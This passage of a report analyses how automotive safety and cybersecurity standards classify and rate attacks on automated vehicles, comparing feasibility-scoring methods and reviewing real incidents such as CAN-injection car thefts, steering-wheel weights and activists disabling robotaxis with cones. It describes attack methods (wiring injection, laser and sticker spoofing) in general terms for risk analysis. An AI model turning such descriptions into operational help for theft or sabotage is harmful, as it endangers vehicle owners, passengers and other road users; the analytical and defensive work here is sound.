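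| Sticker on a sign | No | A damaged sign, yes; an attack, unclear | Probably | Not listed | Yes, by name |
| Mattress in the lane | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| Device on the diagnostic port | No | No | Yes | Yes (18.3) | Yes |
| Cone on the bonnet | No | Unclear | Doubtful | Not listed | No |

The device on the diagnostic port is the easiest case to classify, because all three cybersecurity documents cover it and the SOTIF standard clearly does not. The US guidance covers it outside G.6, in its advice on diagnostic functions and on devices that users add to their cars.

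Mud on a sensor is just as simple to classify if a lorry splashed it there. ISO gives the example of a sensor blocked by ice, which can lead to hazardous behaviour that the driver has to respond to, and mud can do the same. If a person smeared the mud on deliberately, the act meets the definition of an attack in ISO/SAE 21434. Which standard applies therefore depends on the person's intent, which the car cannot detect.

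Both SOTIF and security analyses deal with interference from light and altered signs. A SOTIF analysis normally covers low sun and vandalised signs, while a security analysis covers lasers and stickers optimised to cause a misreading. In principle, this gives two teams a chance to find the problem, but each could assume that the other is dealing with it, particularly since ISO 21448 excludes cybersecurity threats and a security engineer may regard a misread sign as a perception problem.

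A mattress in the lane falls under ISO 21448 because detecting and avoiding it is part of driving. The classification hardly changes if someone throws the mattress there deliberately, because the attacker has not exploited anything specific to the car's electronics and the mattress endangers human drivers too.

None of the documents in the table clearly covers the cone on the bonnet. The car has no fault, and its sensors correctly report an object. A security analyst could argue that the car has lost the availability of its driving function, but by that argument an ordinary obstruction such as a locked gate would also be a cyberattack. A SOTIF analyst could argue that the specification is incomplete because it doesn't say how to handle a cone on the bonnet. That argument is more persuasive if the car has stopped somewhere dangerous, since ISO 21448 covers hazards, not inconvenience. But the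 analyst might also exclude the act as abuse because it is deliberate. A safety case under UL 4600 could include it if the developer anticipates it.

### Cybersecurity, performance limit or crime

Treating these acts as cybersecurity has the advantage that security engineers expect an opponent who adapts. ISO/SAE describe an analysis of what people with malicious intent might do, followed by monitoring for new attack methods after the car is on sale. Regulation 155 legally requires the manufacturer to report the results of its monitoring, including new attacks, at least once a year, and requires the vehicle to supply data for investigating attacks. These legal duties would not apply to laser attacks if the manufacturer treated them in the same way as bad weather.

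Security specialists have begun to treat sensor data as something to protect. *Repport on Cyber-Threat Analysis in Autonomous Vehicular Ecosystems*, written by Cassou-Mounat, Deniau and colleagues for the French research project PRISSMA, lists the data an automated vehicle depends on and the security each kind needs. Satellite time and position need both integrity and availability, but the entry for sensor data specifies only integrity. A false LiDAR echo would violate that requirement, but blinding a camera would not, even though it can hide a pedestrian. The omission may be an oversight, since a separate chapter surveys threats to sensors, but it suggests how a method built around messages can overlook an attack that only removes information.

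The main objection is that the usual security tools do not work against attacks that use light or paint. A car can reject a CAN message that lacks a valid authentication code, but a stop sign carries no such code. Better defences include cameras with overlapping views, comparison with a map, and a planner that slows the car when the data conflict. The perception and planning engineers who build these defences may never read the security analysis.

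The practical argument for handling sensor attacks under SOTIF is that the car needs the same ability to notice a problem and respond whether or not someone caused it deliberately. A white camera image is equally useless whether it comes from the sun or a laser. Under ISO 21448, engineers already search for conditions that trigger errors and test the system against them. Adding vandalised signs and dazzled cameras to that search would take little extra work, and nobody would have to establish a motive.

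The difficulty lies in how SOTIF work demonstrates that a risk is acceptable. ISO give the example of an endurance run of a set number of hours without hazardous behaviour. If errors occur at random at a rate of *r* per hour, the chance of seeing none in *T* hours is

P(no errors) = e^(−*rT*)

This falls to 5% when *rT* is about 3, so a run without errors shows with 95% confidence that the rate is below roughly 3/*T*. A million hours without a dangerous misreading of a sign would put the limit at about three per million hours. But the calculation holds only if future roads resemble the roads in the test. If somebody puts an effective sticker on a sign that 200 of the operator's cars pass each day, it could cause 200 misreadings in a day. The operator could not have predicted these from the endurance run, because a pattern optimised to make a network misread a sign is very unlikely to occur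 by chance.

SOTIF engineers are therefore better placed to decide how the car should respond to a bad image, and security engineers to work out how an attacker could produce one and how many cars it would affect. Czekster recommends a single, broader risk assessment that combines safety, privacy, cybersecurity and physical security. The standards support this only loosely. ISO 26262 requires communication between the disciplines, while ISO/SAE note that coordination "can support" the analysis of specific risks.

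Others might regard most of these acts as ordinary crime. Nobody expects a manufacturer to build a car that can withstand a brick dropped from a bridge, and altering a stop sign endangers human drivers too. On this view, the remedy is policing and prosecution, and designing cars around every possible act of vandalism would make them expensive and overly cautious. There is some precedent for keeping crime separate, since NHTSA handles vehicle theft through a dedicated prevention programme rather than its cybersecurity guidance.

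But an act can be a crime and still create a duty for the manufacturer. Car theft is illegal, yet Annex 5 lists manipulation of remote keys and immobilisers among the threats that manufacturers must assess. Prosecution also comes too late to help the people in the car. A human driver can get out and remove a cone from the bonnet. In a driverless taxi, the only person who can remove it may be a passenger who is afraid to open the door while whoever put it there is still outside. The operator has to decide in advance whether the car may move with the cone in place, how the passenger can get help and how quickly somebody can reach the car.

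## Rating an attack as a safety hazard, 2021 to 2026

A company has to plan for traffic cones placed on the bonnet, loose connectors, low sun and lasers, but it cannot give them all the same effort, so engineers rate each danger to set priorities. They rate faults using hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA), the method in ISO 26262, and attacks using threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA), the method in ISO/SAE 21434. Both methods combine the harm an event could do with some measure of how readily it could happen, and that second measure is hard to apply to attacks.

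### How HARA rates a fault

HARA starts from a hazard in a particular driving situation, such as a car that brakes hard for no reason on a busy motorway. Engineers rate the combination on three scales.

Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (injuries people may well not survive). Exposure runs from E0 to E4 and measures how often the car is in the situation. E2 means less than 1% of its operating time, E3 between 1% and 10%, and E4 more than 10%. Controllability runs from C0 to C3 and measures whether the people involved could still avoid the harm. At C1 at least 99% of drivers could avoid it, at C2 at least 90%, and at C3 fewer than 90%.

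The three ratings together give an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), from A to D, which sets how rigorously the manufacturer has to develop the part. ISO 26262 gives the levels in a lookup table, but when no rating is zero, adding the numbers gives the same result:

S + E + C = 10 gives level D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A

Hazards with lower sums need only ordinary quality management. If the motorway braking rates S3, E4 and C3, the sum is 10 and the level is D. If the same braking were dangerous only in a situation that takes up less than 1% of driving time, the sum would be 8 and the level would be B.

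The sum does not include the probability of the fault itself, because the resulting level sets how unlikely engineers have to make the fault.

### Exposure and controllability when somebody attacks

Exposure ratings suit faults because a fault does not depend on where the car is. Suppose a car spends 0.5% of its driving time on a narrow bridge with no hard shoulder. If a connector fails at a random moment, the chance that the car is on the bridge is about 1 in 200, and E2 is a fair rating. An attacker who wants the car to stop on the bridge will wait there. Every attack then happens in a situation rated as rare in the HARA, so a rating of E2 puts the hazard two levels too low.

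Engineers could give every attack the maximum exposure, but the scale would then no longer separate one attack from another.

Controllability is also a problem, because in an ordinary car the rating mostly describes what the driver can do, and a driverless taxi has no driver. ISO 26262 also counts the reactions of other people at the scene, so some hazards may still be controllable. The driver behind may stop in time if the taxi brakes for a phantom object, and a pedestrian the taxi fails to detect may jump back. But because nobody in the taxi can steer or brake, many analysts would choose C3 to be safe. If controllability is fixed at C3 and exposure at E4, the HARA rating of an attack on a driverless car depends only on severity.

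Some security methods also include controllability. EVITA, a European research project on secure in-car networks, used a four-step scale that runs from accidents an average person could avoid to accidents nobody could avoid. Benyahya, Lenard and colleagues examined 23 publications in *A Systematic Review of Threat Analysis and Risk Assessment Methodologies* (2023) and concluded that EVITA suits only Levels 0 to 2 because it relies on a driver. In other methods controllability is optional, and it can refer to the reaction of either the driver or the ADS.

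Counting the ADS's reaction as a safeguard is risky when the ADS is the target. If a laser has put a phantom object into the LiDAR data, the planner that is supposed to control the situation is working from false data. An emergency brake with its own radar would be a better safeguard to count, provided the attack does not affect it too.

### The steps of a TARA

A TARA uses attack feasibility, meaning how little effort an attack needs, in place of exposure. In *Security Risk Analysis Methodologies for Automotive Systems*, Abouelnaga and Jakobs (2023) explain the steps using the example of a false brake message, which is shown beside the cone in the table.

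| Step | False brake message | Cone on the bonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Asset and the property it could lose | Messages to the brakes; integrity | The driving function; availability |
| Damage scenario | Full braking at high speed causes a collision | A taxi stands in traffic with a passenger inside |
| Threat scenario | Somebody imitates the brake messages | Somebody places an object that keeps the ADS from driving on |
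| Attack path | From the diagnostic port through the gateway to the brake ECU | Walk up to the waiting car and put the cone on it |

Engineers then rate the impact of the damage and the feasibility of the path, and combine the two into a risk value from 1 to 5. They use this value to decide whether to reduce the risk, avoid it, share it (for example through insurance) or accept it.

One threat usually has several attack paths. If any one of them is enough, the analyst uses the rating of the easiest. If the attacker has to complete several acts, EVITA uses the rating of the hardest. By that rule, a fusion system that fails only when both camera and LiDAR fail gets the same rating as the better-protected sensor. The rule can mislead when a single object deceives both sensors, as the 3D-printed cone did in 2021.

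The cone on the bonnet may never be rated. Xie and Wang (2026), in *Cybersecurity Threat Analysis and Risk Assessment for Intelligent Connected Vehicles*, find attack paths by working inwards from a car's external interfaces, such as the diagnostic port, USB, Bluetooth and the mobile network. That search would find the false brake message but miss the cone, which uses no interface, unless somebody thought of adding it.

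### Adding up the impact

ISO/SAE 21434 separates impact into safety, financial, operational and privacy harm, and rates each as negligible, moderate, major or severe. The safety ratings correspond to S0 to S3 in HARA. Xie and Wang turn the ratings into points and add them:

| Rating | Safety or financial | Operational or privacy |
|---|---|---|
| Negligible | 0 | 0 |
| Moderate | 10 | 1 |
| Major | 100 | 10 |
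| Severe | 1,000 | 100 |

A total below 20 counts as negligible, 20 to 99 as moderate, 100 to 999 as major and anything higher as severe.

Oddly, an attack that causes light or moderate injuries and no other harm scores 10 points, so its overall impact is "negligible". *A pragmatic Approach to apply HEAVENS Threat-Level for Attack Feasibility Determination*, by Röttgermann, Blossey and Schülting, points out that the standard also lets analysts concentrate on the most critical category. This would keep the injuries at "moderate".

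If the cone is used on a taxi waiting at a red light on a slow city street, nobody is hurt, but the car loses its core function. This is severe operational harm, which scores 100 points and makes the impact major. On a fast road, where a lorry might hit the stationary car, fatal injuries would add 1,000 points and make the impact severe. Because the attacker chooses the road, rating only the slow street is the same mistake as giving the bridge a low exposure.

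### Three ways to rate feasibility

Annex G of ISO/SAE 21434 gives three methods for rating attack feasibility, and the manufacturer chooses among them. All three use the same four ratings, from high to very low, where "high" means the attack is easy.

**Attack potential** adds up what an attacker would need.

| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Up to a day 0; a week 1; a month 4; six months 17; longer 19 |
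| Expertise | Layman 0; proficient 3; expert 6; several experts 8 |
| Knowledge of the target | Public 0; restricted 3; confidential 7; strictly confidential 11 |
| Window of opportunity | Unlimited 0; easy 1; moderate 4; difficult 10 |
| Equipment | Standard 0; specialised 4; bespoke 7; several bespoke items 9 |

A sum of up to 13 means high feasibility, 14 to 19 medium, 20 to 24 low, and 25 or more very low.

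Publications that reproduce this scheme differ only in the row for elapsed time. Six months of work scores 17 points in Xie and Wang's version, 10 in the EVITA version that Abouelnaga and Jakobs describe, and 4 in Röttgermann and colleagues' version. Xie and Wang also give three months where the table above has one, apparently a misprint. The difference between 4 and 17 points can move an attack's rating from high to medium, or from medium to very low.

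**CVSS exploitability** comes from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which security teams in many industries use to rate software flaws. Annex G borrows one of its formulas:

E = 8.22 × V × C × P × U

*V* is the attack vector, meaning how close the attacker has to be. *C* is complexity (0.77 if low, 0.44 if high). *P* is the level of privileges the attacker needs beforehand (0.85 for none, 0.62 for low, 0.27 for high). *U* is 0.85 if the attack needs no action by a user and 0.62 if it does. The result lies between 0.12 and 3.89, and the annex divides that range into four nearly equal bands: very low up to 1.05, low up to 1.99, medium up to 2.95 and high above that.

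**The attack vector method** uses only the first of those four metrics. The next table shows its ratings and the highest value the CVSS formula can reach for each vector.

| Attack vector | Example | *V* | Vector method | Highest possible *E* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network | The mobile phone network | 0.85 | High | 3.89, high |
| Adjacent | Bluetooth from nearby | 0.62 | Medium | 2.84, medium |
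| Local | A file on a USB stick | 0.55 | Low | 2.52, medium |
| Physical | Hands on the car | 0.20 | Very low | 0.91, very low |

Abouelnaga and Jakobs give 0.75 as the top value of *V*, but CVSS uses 0.85, and only 0.85 produces the maximum of 3.89. The discrepancy does not affect the last row, which covers attacks that require touching the car. These attacks cannot score above 0.91, however simple they are, so CVSS rates them all as very low.

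### A cone and a laser through all three methods

Putting a cone on a waiting taxi takes seconds and requires no skill, no secret knowledge and no equipment except the cone. The attack potential is 0, or 1 if the analyst rates the opportunity "easy" instead of "unlimited" because the taxi has to stop first. Both values mean that feasibility is high. In the CVSS formula, the attack gets the values most favorable to the attacker for complexity, privileges and user interaction, but the physical vector limits the result to 0.91, which means very low feasibility. The vector method also rates feasibility as very low.

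By comparison, a laser attack that creates a phantom object ahead of a moving taxi and makes it brake hard scores 34 points, far into the very low feasibility band, if the attacker has to develop the method from scratch. Six months of work adds 17 points, expertise 6, restricted knowledge of the sensor 3, a moving target 4 and specialised equipment 4.

CVSS has no attack-vector category for attacks that use light. An analyst might reasonably choose "adjacent", because the attacker works from nearby without touching the car. With high complexity, no privileges and no user interaction, the exploitability score is 1.62, which corresponds to low feasibility, whereas the vector method gives medium feasibility for the same attack.

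If the sudden stop causes severe injuries that the victims will probably survive, the laser's impact is rated major, as the cone's was on the slow street. Xie and Wang's risk matrix then turns each rating into a risk.

| Impact | High feasibility | Medium feasibility | Low feasibility | Very low feasibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | Critical | High | Medium | Low |
| Major | High | Medium | Low | Very low |
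| Moderate | Medium | Low | Very low | Very low |
| Negligible | Very low | Very low | Very low | Very low |

| Method | Risk from the cone | Risk from the laser |
|---|---|---|
| Attack potential | High | Very low |
| CVSS exploitability | Very low | Low |
| Attack vector | Very low | Medium |

Xie and Wang reduce any risk rated medium or above. Using attack potential, the company would have to reduce the cone's risk but could accept the laser's. Using attack vector, it would have to reduce the laser's risk but could accept the cone's, and using CVSS, it could accept both. On a fast road, where the cone's impact is severe, the gap between methods is just as wide: the cone's risk is critical by attack potential and low by the other two.

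In the last column of the matrix, where feasibility is very low, even a severe impact produces only a low risk. A company that combined this matrix and threshold with CVSS or the vector method would therefore never have to reduce the risk of an attack that involves touching the car, even one where a device on the diagnostic port disables the brakes and kills somebody.

The laser's attack-potential score is also unstable. With EVITA's points for six months, the total would be 27, still very low feasibility, but with the points given by Röttgermann and colleagues it would be 21, or low. Publishing the method could change the score much more. If a proficient person could then copy the attack within a week using public information, the total would be 1 + 3 + 0 + 4 + 4 = 12, which is high feasibility. The rating would go from lowest to highest without any change to the car, and the company would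 have to notice the publication and repeat its analysis.

### Why the methods disagree

*In-depth exploration on ISO/SAE 21434 and its correlations with existing standards*, by Costantino, De Vincenzi and Matteucci, describes a study of the draft standard by Powley and colleagues. The study showed that the three methods are not equivalent or interchangeable, and that a poor choice could lead to misinformed decisions. Röttgermann and colleagues, who assess companies against the standard, also expect the methods to give different ratings. They describe the vector method as using only "distance".

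The case for using distance is that remote attackers can do more damage, but a TARA already rates damage separately. Someone who attacks over the mobile network can reach thousands of cars from another country, while someone with a cone can stop one car and may get caught. EVITA includes this difference in its severity rating, which is higher for harm that affects several vehicles. Counting it under feasibility confuses how much damage an attack can do with how easy it is to carry out, and makes the easiest attack in this report look like the hardest.

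Much of the problem arises because the CVSS formula was designed for information technology. The need for physical access is a real obstacle to attacking an office server, which usually stands behind a locked door, but less of an obstacle with a taxi that stops beside strangers all day. Oberti, Sanchez and colleagues (2023), in *PSP Framework*, question whether feasibility models from information technology suit cars at all.

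Costantino and colleagues analysed a case in which physical access makes an attack easier. A car's electric window has a sensor that stops it from closing on somebody's hand, and an attacker could disable the sensor through the vehicle's network connection or the diagnostic port. The attack potential method rated the feasibility of the diagnostic port route as medium and the network route as low. The vector method would reverse that order.

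Attack potential is the best of the three for physical attacks because it measures the effort the attacker has to make, but it still depends heavily on how the analyst sets it up. Costantino and colleagues gave each factor one to four points instead of using the standard's weights, and counted only a total of 5 or less as high. On that scale the cone scores 5 (high) if the opportunity is rated "unlimited" and 6 (medium) if it is rated "easy".

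Röttgermann and colleagues tested another variant, HEAVENS, which leaves out elapsed time and gives the other four factors equal weight. They compared it with attack potential for all 256 combinations of those factors. The two gave the same rating in 189 cases and never differed by more than one level. To make the comparison possible, the researchers set elapsed time to half the sum of the other four scores, which built in some of the agreement. They did not compare either set of ratings with actual attacks.

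No feasibility method estimates how often an attack will happen. A high rating means that many people could carry out the attack, whether or not anyone wants to. EVITA's analysts consider motives, from insurance fraud to a hacker's reputation, when they look for threats, but the feasibility score measures only effort. Someone could defend a low priority for the cone by arguing that few people would bother. Evidence from the street could confirm or refute that claim about behaviour, whereas in the CVSS formula the judgement is implicit in the constant 0.20.

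The choice of method can also affect which attacks are tested. Approval tests under Regulation 155 concentrate on high-rated risks, so a manufacturer that uses the vector method could unintentionally steer them away from physical attacks. ISO/SAE 21434 sets no threshold above which a company must act, and Costantino and colleagues warn that two companies could treat the same risk differently.

### Rating an altered sign

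Altering a road sign with a sticker is also hard to rate because the attack takes much more effort to invent than to repeat. McAfee's researchers needed expertise and a test camera to discover that a strip of tape could make a camera read a 35 speed-limit sign as 85, but anyone who has read about the attack can repeat it with only the tape.

Hamon and Junklewitz, in *Exploring the Feasibility of Physical Adversarial Attacks*, apply a cybersecurity risk framework to an attack of this kind, using the example of GRAPHITE, a published program that designs patches to make a sign-recognition network give the wrong answer. They treat risk as the likelihood of an attack multiplied by its impact. Because they consider meaningful numbers for machine learning systems very hard to obtain, they examine feasibility through two questions instead of a score.

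Reproducibility is whether a security analyst can repeat an attack from the published description and code. Research code often lacks settings or documentation, and a result can depend on random starting values or the exact version of a network. Applicability is whether an attacker could carry out the attack on a real street.

These questions help an analyst judge whether others can reproduce an attack, which an attack potential rating can obscure. An attack with a published success rate of 90% may still be hard to carry out. If nobody else can get the code to work, the attack needs an expert, and the analyst should add points for expertise and time. Those points should be removed once somebody releases a reliable tool. The tape on the speed limit sign would easily pass the reproducibility test for a 2016 Tesla with the affected camera, but an analyst would have to try it on a car with different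 software.

### Attempts to adapt the ratings

Several researchers have modified TARA for automated vehicles. In *TARA+AD*, Loskin (2023) worked from a draft of ISO/SAE 21434, found no single method that met all its requirements, and combined two existing ones. Benyahya, Collen and colleagues (2025) make the most detailed proposal in *TARA 2.0 for Connected and Automated Vehicles*. They start from attack potential because they consider the other two methods limited to software and network vulnerabilities.

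TARA 2.0 adds the car's automation level to the five factors of attack potential, on the reasoning that an attack is more likely to succeed when no person in the car or at a remote centre can interrupt it. It scores each of the six factors from 0 to 3. In a demonstration on a Level 4 vehicle design, an attack path involving false satellite positions on the internal network had a feasibility rating of medium, which would have been high at Level 5.

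With the added factor, the rating at least reflects the absence of a driver. But the factor has the same value for every attack on a given car, even though a human can help against only some attacks. For example, a remote operator might notice that a taxi has drifted off its route, but cannot remove a cone from its bonnet.

A change to the impact rating may matter more for the cone. TARA 2.0 lets analysts weight each kind of harm from 0 to 10, whereas the usual formula fixes safety and financial harm at 10 and operational and privacy harm at 1. The researchers made the change mainly so that privacy harm could count for more. It would also let an operator give operational harm, such as a stranded taxi, up to ten times as much weight as before.

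TARA 2.0 also addresses subjective judgement. By the researchers' count, six of the seven steps in an ordinary TARA depend on expert opinion, so they give each result an objectivity index. The index is the average of four scores between 0 and 1 for the experts' certainty, peer review, use of measuring tools and impartiality. In the demonstration, impartiality scored 0.5 because the experts came from vehicle manufacturers. The index helps identify unreliable ratings, but the experts also supply its scores, and they can confidently agree on a wrong rating.

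The standards bodies are working on a supplement, ISO/SAE 8475. One of its two new ideas, cybersecurity assurance levels (CAL), would set how thoroughly a company must do its security work, much as the ASIL does for safety. A draft had three levels, according to GlobalPlatform's *Overview of ISO PAS 8475* (2025). *Cybersecurity Assurance Levels Supporting ISO/SAE 21434 Objectives* (Wooderson, 2026) explains that engineers would choose the level from the impact and the attack vector. This could carry the bias against physical attacks into a second document. The example table in the 2021 standard already assigns less rigorous work to a physical attack than to a remote one with the same impact. Under one proposal Wooderson presents, the lowest level would need no cybersecurity assessment.

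Targeted attack feasibility (TAF) is the rating that a part should have once its defences are in place. For example, a manufacturer could tell a supplier that forging a brake message must have very low feasibility. This works for CAN, where a secret key makes forgery harder. It does not help with the cone, because nothing a supplier builds into the car will make it harder to put a cone on the bonnet. The company can only reduce the impact.

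ISO/SAE 8475 is late. Krzeszewski's *Updates on ISO SAE CS activities* (2024) gave a plan to publish it by the end of July 2025. In December 2025, Wooderson's *Update on ISO/SAE PAS 8475 and TR 8477* (2025) gave the first quarter of 2026 instead. The German standards body's catalogue entry, DIN's *ISO/SAE DPAS 8475* (2026), still lists a draft, dated July 2026. Work on it has also delayed the second edition of ISO/SAE 21434. Krzeszewski's *ISO/SAE 21434 2nd Edition* (2025) states that this edition will keep the same scope, which excludes systems outside the vehicle.

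### Analysing a stop without scoring it

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) does not estimate likelihood. Nancy Leveson of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology developed it for accidents in which every component works as designed but the system does something dangerous. That description fits a taxi that correctly detects a cone and stays where it is.

The analysis has four steps. First, engineers list the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that lead to them. Then they draw the control structure, which shows who or what gives commands to whom and what information comes back. For a driverless taxi, the ADS commands the brakes, staff at a remote centre can instruct the ADS, and sensors and cameras send information to both. Next, they look for unsafe control actions. A command can be unsafe because it is missing, is given in the wrong situation, comes too early or too late,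 or stops too soon or lasts too long. Finally, they work out how each unsafe action could come about.

Take this one: *the ADS holds the brakes on while the taxi stands in a live traffic lane and could safely leave it.* The command lasts too long. Engineers might find these causes:

- The planner treats any object on the bonnet as a reason to stay put, and somebody has put a cone there.
- A laser or a patch of dirt makes the LiDAR report an obstacle ahead.
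- Remote staff can see that the way is clear but have no authority to move the car.
- A flooded CAN bus prevents the command to release the brakes from arriving.

The same list can include faults, performance limits, attacks and gaps in the operator's procedures. The cone can be listed without a feasibility score. Engineers use the list to derive a requirement, such as that the taxi must leave a live lane within a set time unless a person is touching it or standing in its path. This single requirement covers the cone, the laser and the dirt.

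The requirement to release the brakes has to be checked for hazards it could create, because releasing them is unsafe if the object on the bonnet is a person leaning on it. The car would need to tell a cone from a person reliably, or remote staff would have to confirm which it is, and either solution can fail.

William Young and Leveson adapted the method for security as STPA-Sec. Its users assume that somebody wants to cause the unsafe action and will work to keep it going. An analyst might consider, for example, a group that puts cones on 20 taxis at once. If remote staff need three minutes to release each taxi and only two people are on duty, the last taxi would wait half an hour. In the ordinary analysis, a three-minute release might look like an adequate safeguard. An analyst who searched only the car's interfaces would also miss the weakness in staffing.

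STPA has drawbacks. If an ADS has 30 control actions and engineers consider each of the four ways an action can be unsafe in ten situations, they have 1,200 combinations to examine. The method does not rank what they find. It is also only as complete as the control structure they draw. If they leave out the remote centre, they will not discover that it can be overwhelmed.

A company with a limited budget still has to decide what to fix first, so some researchers combine the approaches. Benyahya and colleagues describe a method by Ghosh and colleagues that joins TARA to STPA-Sec for perception systems and adds factors for how robust the AI is and how well existing defences work. They note that the method complicates the risk calculation. A simpler combination would use STPA-Sec to find the dangerous stops and attack potential to rank the ways of causing them. The cone would then be on the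 list from the start, and would rank near the top because its attack potential score is 0 or 1.

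## Attacks on vehicles in public use, 2022 to 2026

Feasibility ratings do not show whether anyone will actually attack a car, but by 2026 the actions of thieves, protesters and vandals had provided some evidence. Thieves were starting cars through their wiring, some owners were deceiving the systems that check whether they are paying attention, and people on the street were stopping driverless taxis with cones or by standing in the way. Very few of these incidents resembled the attacks on cameras and LiDAR that researchers had spent a decade testing.

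### Stealing a car through its wiring

In July 2022 thieves stole a Toyota RAV4 belonging to Ian Tabor, an automotive cybersecurity researcher. A few weeks earlier somebody had damaged the car in what looked like vandalism. After the theft, Tabor used Toyota's online service to read the car's fault codes, which pointed to the CAN network. He found dark web sellers offering devices for stealing particular models, bought one for Toyota and Lexus cars, and asked the engineer Ken Tindell to help work out what it did.

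Tindell (2023), in *The CAN Injection attack*, explains that the owner's key and the car exchange well-encrypted radio messages. After accepting the key, the ECU that handles it sends unprotected messages over CAN to the engine and the doors. The thieves removed a panel to reach the wires from outside the car, connected their device and imitated the ECU's message. The designers had secured the system's outer boundary and assumed that nobody could get behind it.

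The device also kept other ECUs from transmitting, which defeats some security chips that detect and destroy false messages. Tindell therefore sees only two practical defences, a gateway or message authentication, and prefers authentication, which manufacturers could add to some existing cars through a software update. The US National Vulnerability Database entry, *CVE-2023-29389*, lists only the 2021 RAV4, but Tindell found sellers offering devices for many models from many manufacturers.

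CVSS and the attack vector method would both rate the feasibility of this theft as very low because it requires touching the car. The attack potential method would rate it as high, which agrees with the thieves' behaviour. A thief who buys the device needs almost no time, skill or knowledge, so even with 4 points for a limited opportunity and 7 for bespoke equipment, the total is 11, which is within the range for high feasibility.

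They also had a good financial reason. In 2021 the police in Hyogo, Japan, attributed the theft of more than 192 luxury cars across the country to this method, with losses of 950 million yen ($8.6 million), or about $45,000 per car, according to SoraNews24's *Japanese police struggling with growing number of CAN invaders* (2021). Toyota GB, the company's British arm, puts the price of a device at £2,500 to £4,000, so one theft could pay for it several times over. The method was still in use in December 2025, if the police in Tokyo are right. They arrested three people over a theft that month and seized such a device, as Adnkronos' *3 Brazilians Arrested in Toyota Luxury Car Theft Case* (2026) reports. The police suspect the three of stealing about 50 vehicles worth 450 million yen, which the suspects deny.

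Most other theft figures mix several methods. The Japan Times (2024) gives police totals of 710 Land Cruisers stolen by any method in 2022 and 643 in 2023. In England and Wales, police recorded 129,727 motor vehicle thefts in 2024. The British government's factsheet *Crime and Policing Bill* (2025) cites a police estimate that thieves use electronic devices in about 60% of vehicle thefts in London, a figure that includes devices that relay the signal from a key inside the owner's house. In Australia, Victoria Police's *800 key cloning devices seized as police confront escalating car theft* (2026) estimates that thieves take more than 10,000 cars a year in the state by copying or imitating keys, a related technique. Nobody has published a reliable count of attacks through the wiring alone.

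These methods have not brought car theft back to its old level either. Japan had 6,386 car thefts in 2025, 5% more than in 2024 but about a tenth of the 2003 peak, according to the Japan Security Systems Association's annual report on car and motorcycle theft (2026). NFDA's *Crime and Policing Act 2026 strengthens UK vehicle security* (2026) also describes a long-term decline in Britain.

### What the makers and lawmakers did about theft

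Toyota GB says it introduced better security hardware on the targeted Lexus models in October 2021 and on Toyota models a year later, and that thefts of those models then fell significantly, but it gives no figures. For some older cars it offers, at the owner's expense, a metal plate that blocks access to the wiring, and it announced an electronic upgrade that owners might also have to pay for. Leigh Day, a law firm investigating a group claim against the company, estimates in *Toyota and Lexus owners could be owed compensation* that more than 120,000 cars sold in Britain since 2012 may be vulnerable. Because of the possible claim, the firm has an interest in a high number.

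Toyota did not recall the cars, although criminals had used the attack to steal them. British rules reserve recalls for defects that could injure somebody, and Toyota GB points out that theft does not qualify. Fiat Chrysler had recalled the Jeep even though only researchers had attacked it. Both attacks depended on ECUs trusting false CAN messages. The two cases were treated differently because the harm differed, but the weakness remains in the Toyotas, whose brakes and steering use the same kind of network.

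Britain has also legislated against the devices used to steal vehicles. Prosecutors previously had to prove that somebody carrying one intended to steal a car. The Crime and Policing Act 2026 makes it an offence to possess, make or supply an electronic device for use in vehicle theft, punishable by up to five years in prison. Sources conflict on whether the offences are in force yet. *New legislation strengthens action against keyless vehicle theft*, a press statement from the British police partnership NVCRP, calls possession "now a criminal offence". But the official text of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* marks a companion section on these offences as not yet in force, and a guide by the law firm DWF, also titled *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, lists these measures among those awaiting commencement. The official text and the guide are better evidence on this point than the press statement.

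### Owners who deceive their own cars

A Level 2 car steers while a person supervises, so it has to check that the person is still there. Many cars do this by measuring the small force of a hand on the steering wheel. Companies have sold weights that clip onto the wheel and exert a similar force. The car then treats the weight as a hand and stops reminding the driver to pay attention.

This is a simple form of sensor spoofing by the car's owner. It differs from an attack by a stranger because the owner has unlimited access and usually does not want a crash, and the people most at risk without having agreed to it are passengers and other road users.

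In June 2018 NHTSA sent a cease-and-desist letter to the company behind one such product, Autopilot Buddy, which was designed for Teslas. Such a letter can stop one seller, but the product is so simple that other sellers can easily take its place. A change to the car itself has a wider effect. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars in the United States because the controls on its Autosteer feature might not do enough to prevent misuse, and it issued a software update that added more warnings. In April 2024 NHTSA began examining whether that remedy was adequate. The recall concerned inattentive drivers in general, not just those who put a weight on the wheel.

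A weight does not affect a camera that tracks the driver's eyes, though an owner can try to deceive the camera in other ways. Nobody has published how many drivers use these products, so their contribution to crashes is unknown.

### Cones, eggs and fire

A driverless taxi has no driver to monitor, and the attacks on it have come from people outside. *Angry San Franciscans are sabotaging Waymo and Cruise robotaxis* (Taylor, 2023) reports that Safe Street Rebel, an anonymous group in San Francisco, posted a video in July 2023 showing how to disable one by putting a traffic cone on its bonnet. State regulators were about to decide whether Waymo and General Motors' Cruise could carry paying passengers in the city at all hours, and they approved this in August.

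KQED's *SF Activists Protest, Immobilize Driverless Cars With Traffic Cones* describes two masked people running up to a car on a busy street and placing a cone on it. The car's side lights began flashing and it did not move. The pair confirmed that nobody was inside, then left on electric bicycles. The group had done this dozens of times over a few months. One organiser called a cone on an expensive car "a funny image that could captivate people", so the purpose was at least partly publicity.

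According to Wyoming Public Media (2023), the protesters made it a rule to avoid bus routes and cars with passengers, but considered any other busy street acceptable. These rules reduced the danger but did not remove it, since a fire engine may need to use a street that is not on a bus route.

News reports give different explanations for why the cone works. Wyoming Public Media said it confuses the car's sensors. Ziwen Wan, one of the researchers behind PlanFuzz, told KQED that developers program such cars to be overly conservative, though Wan's evidence came from open-source software, not from Waymo or Cruise. Neither company answered KQED's questions. Another sensor would help if the cone blocks part of the car's view, but not if the planner is programmed to keep the car still whenever something is on the bonnet.

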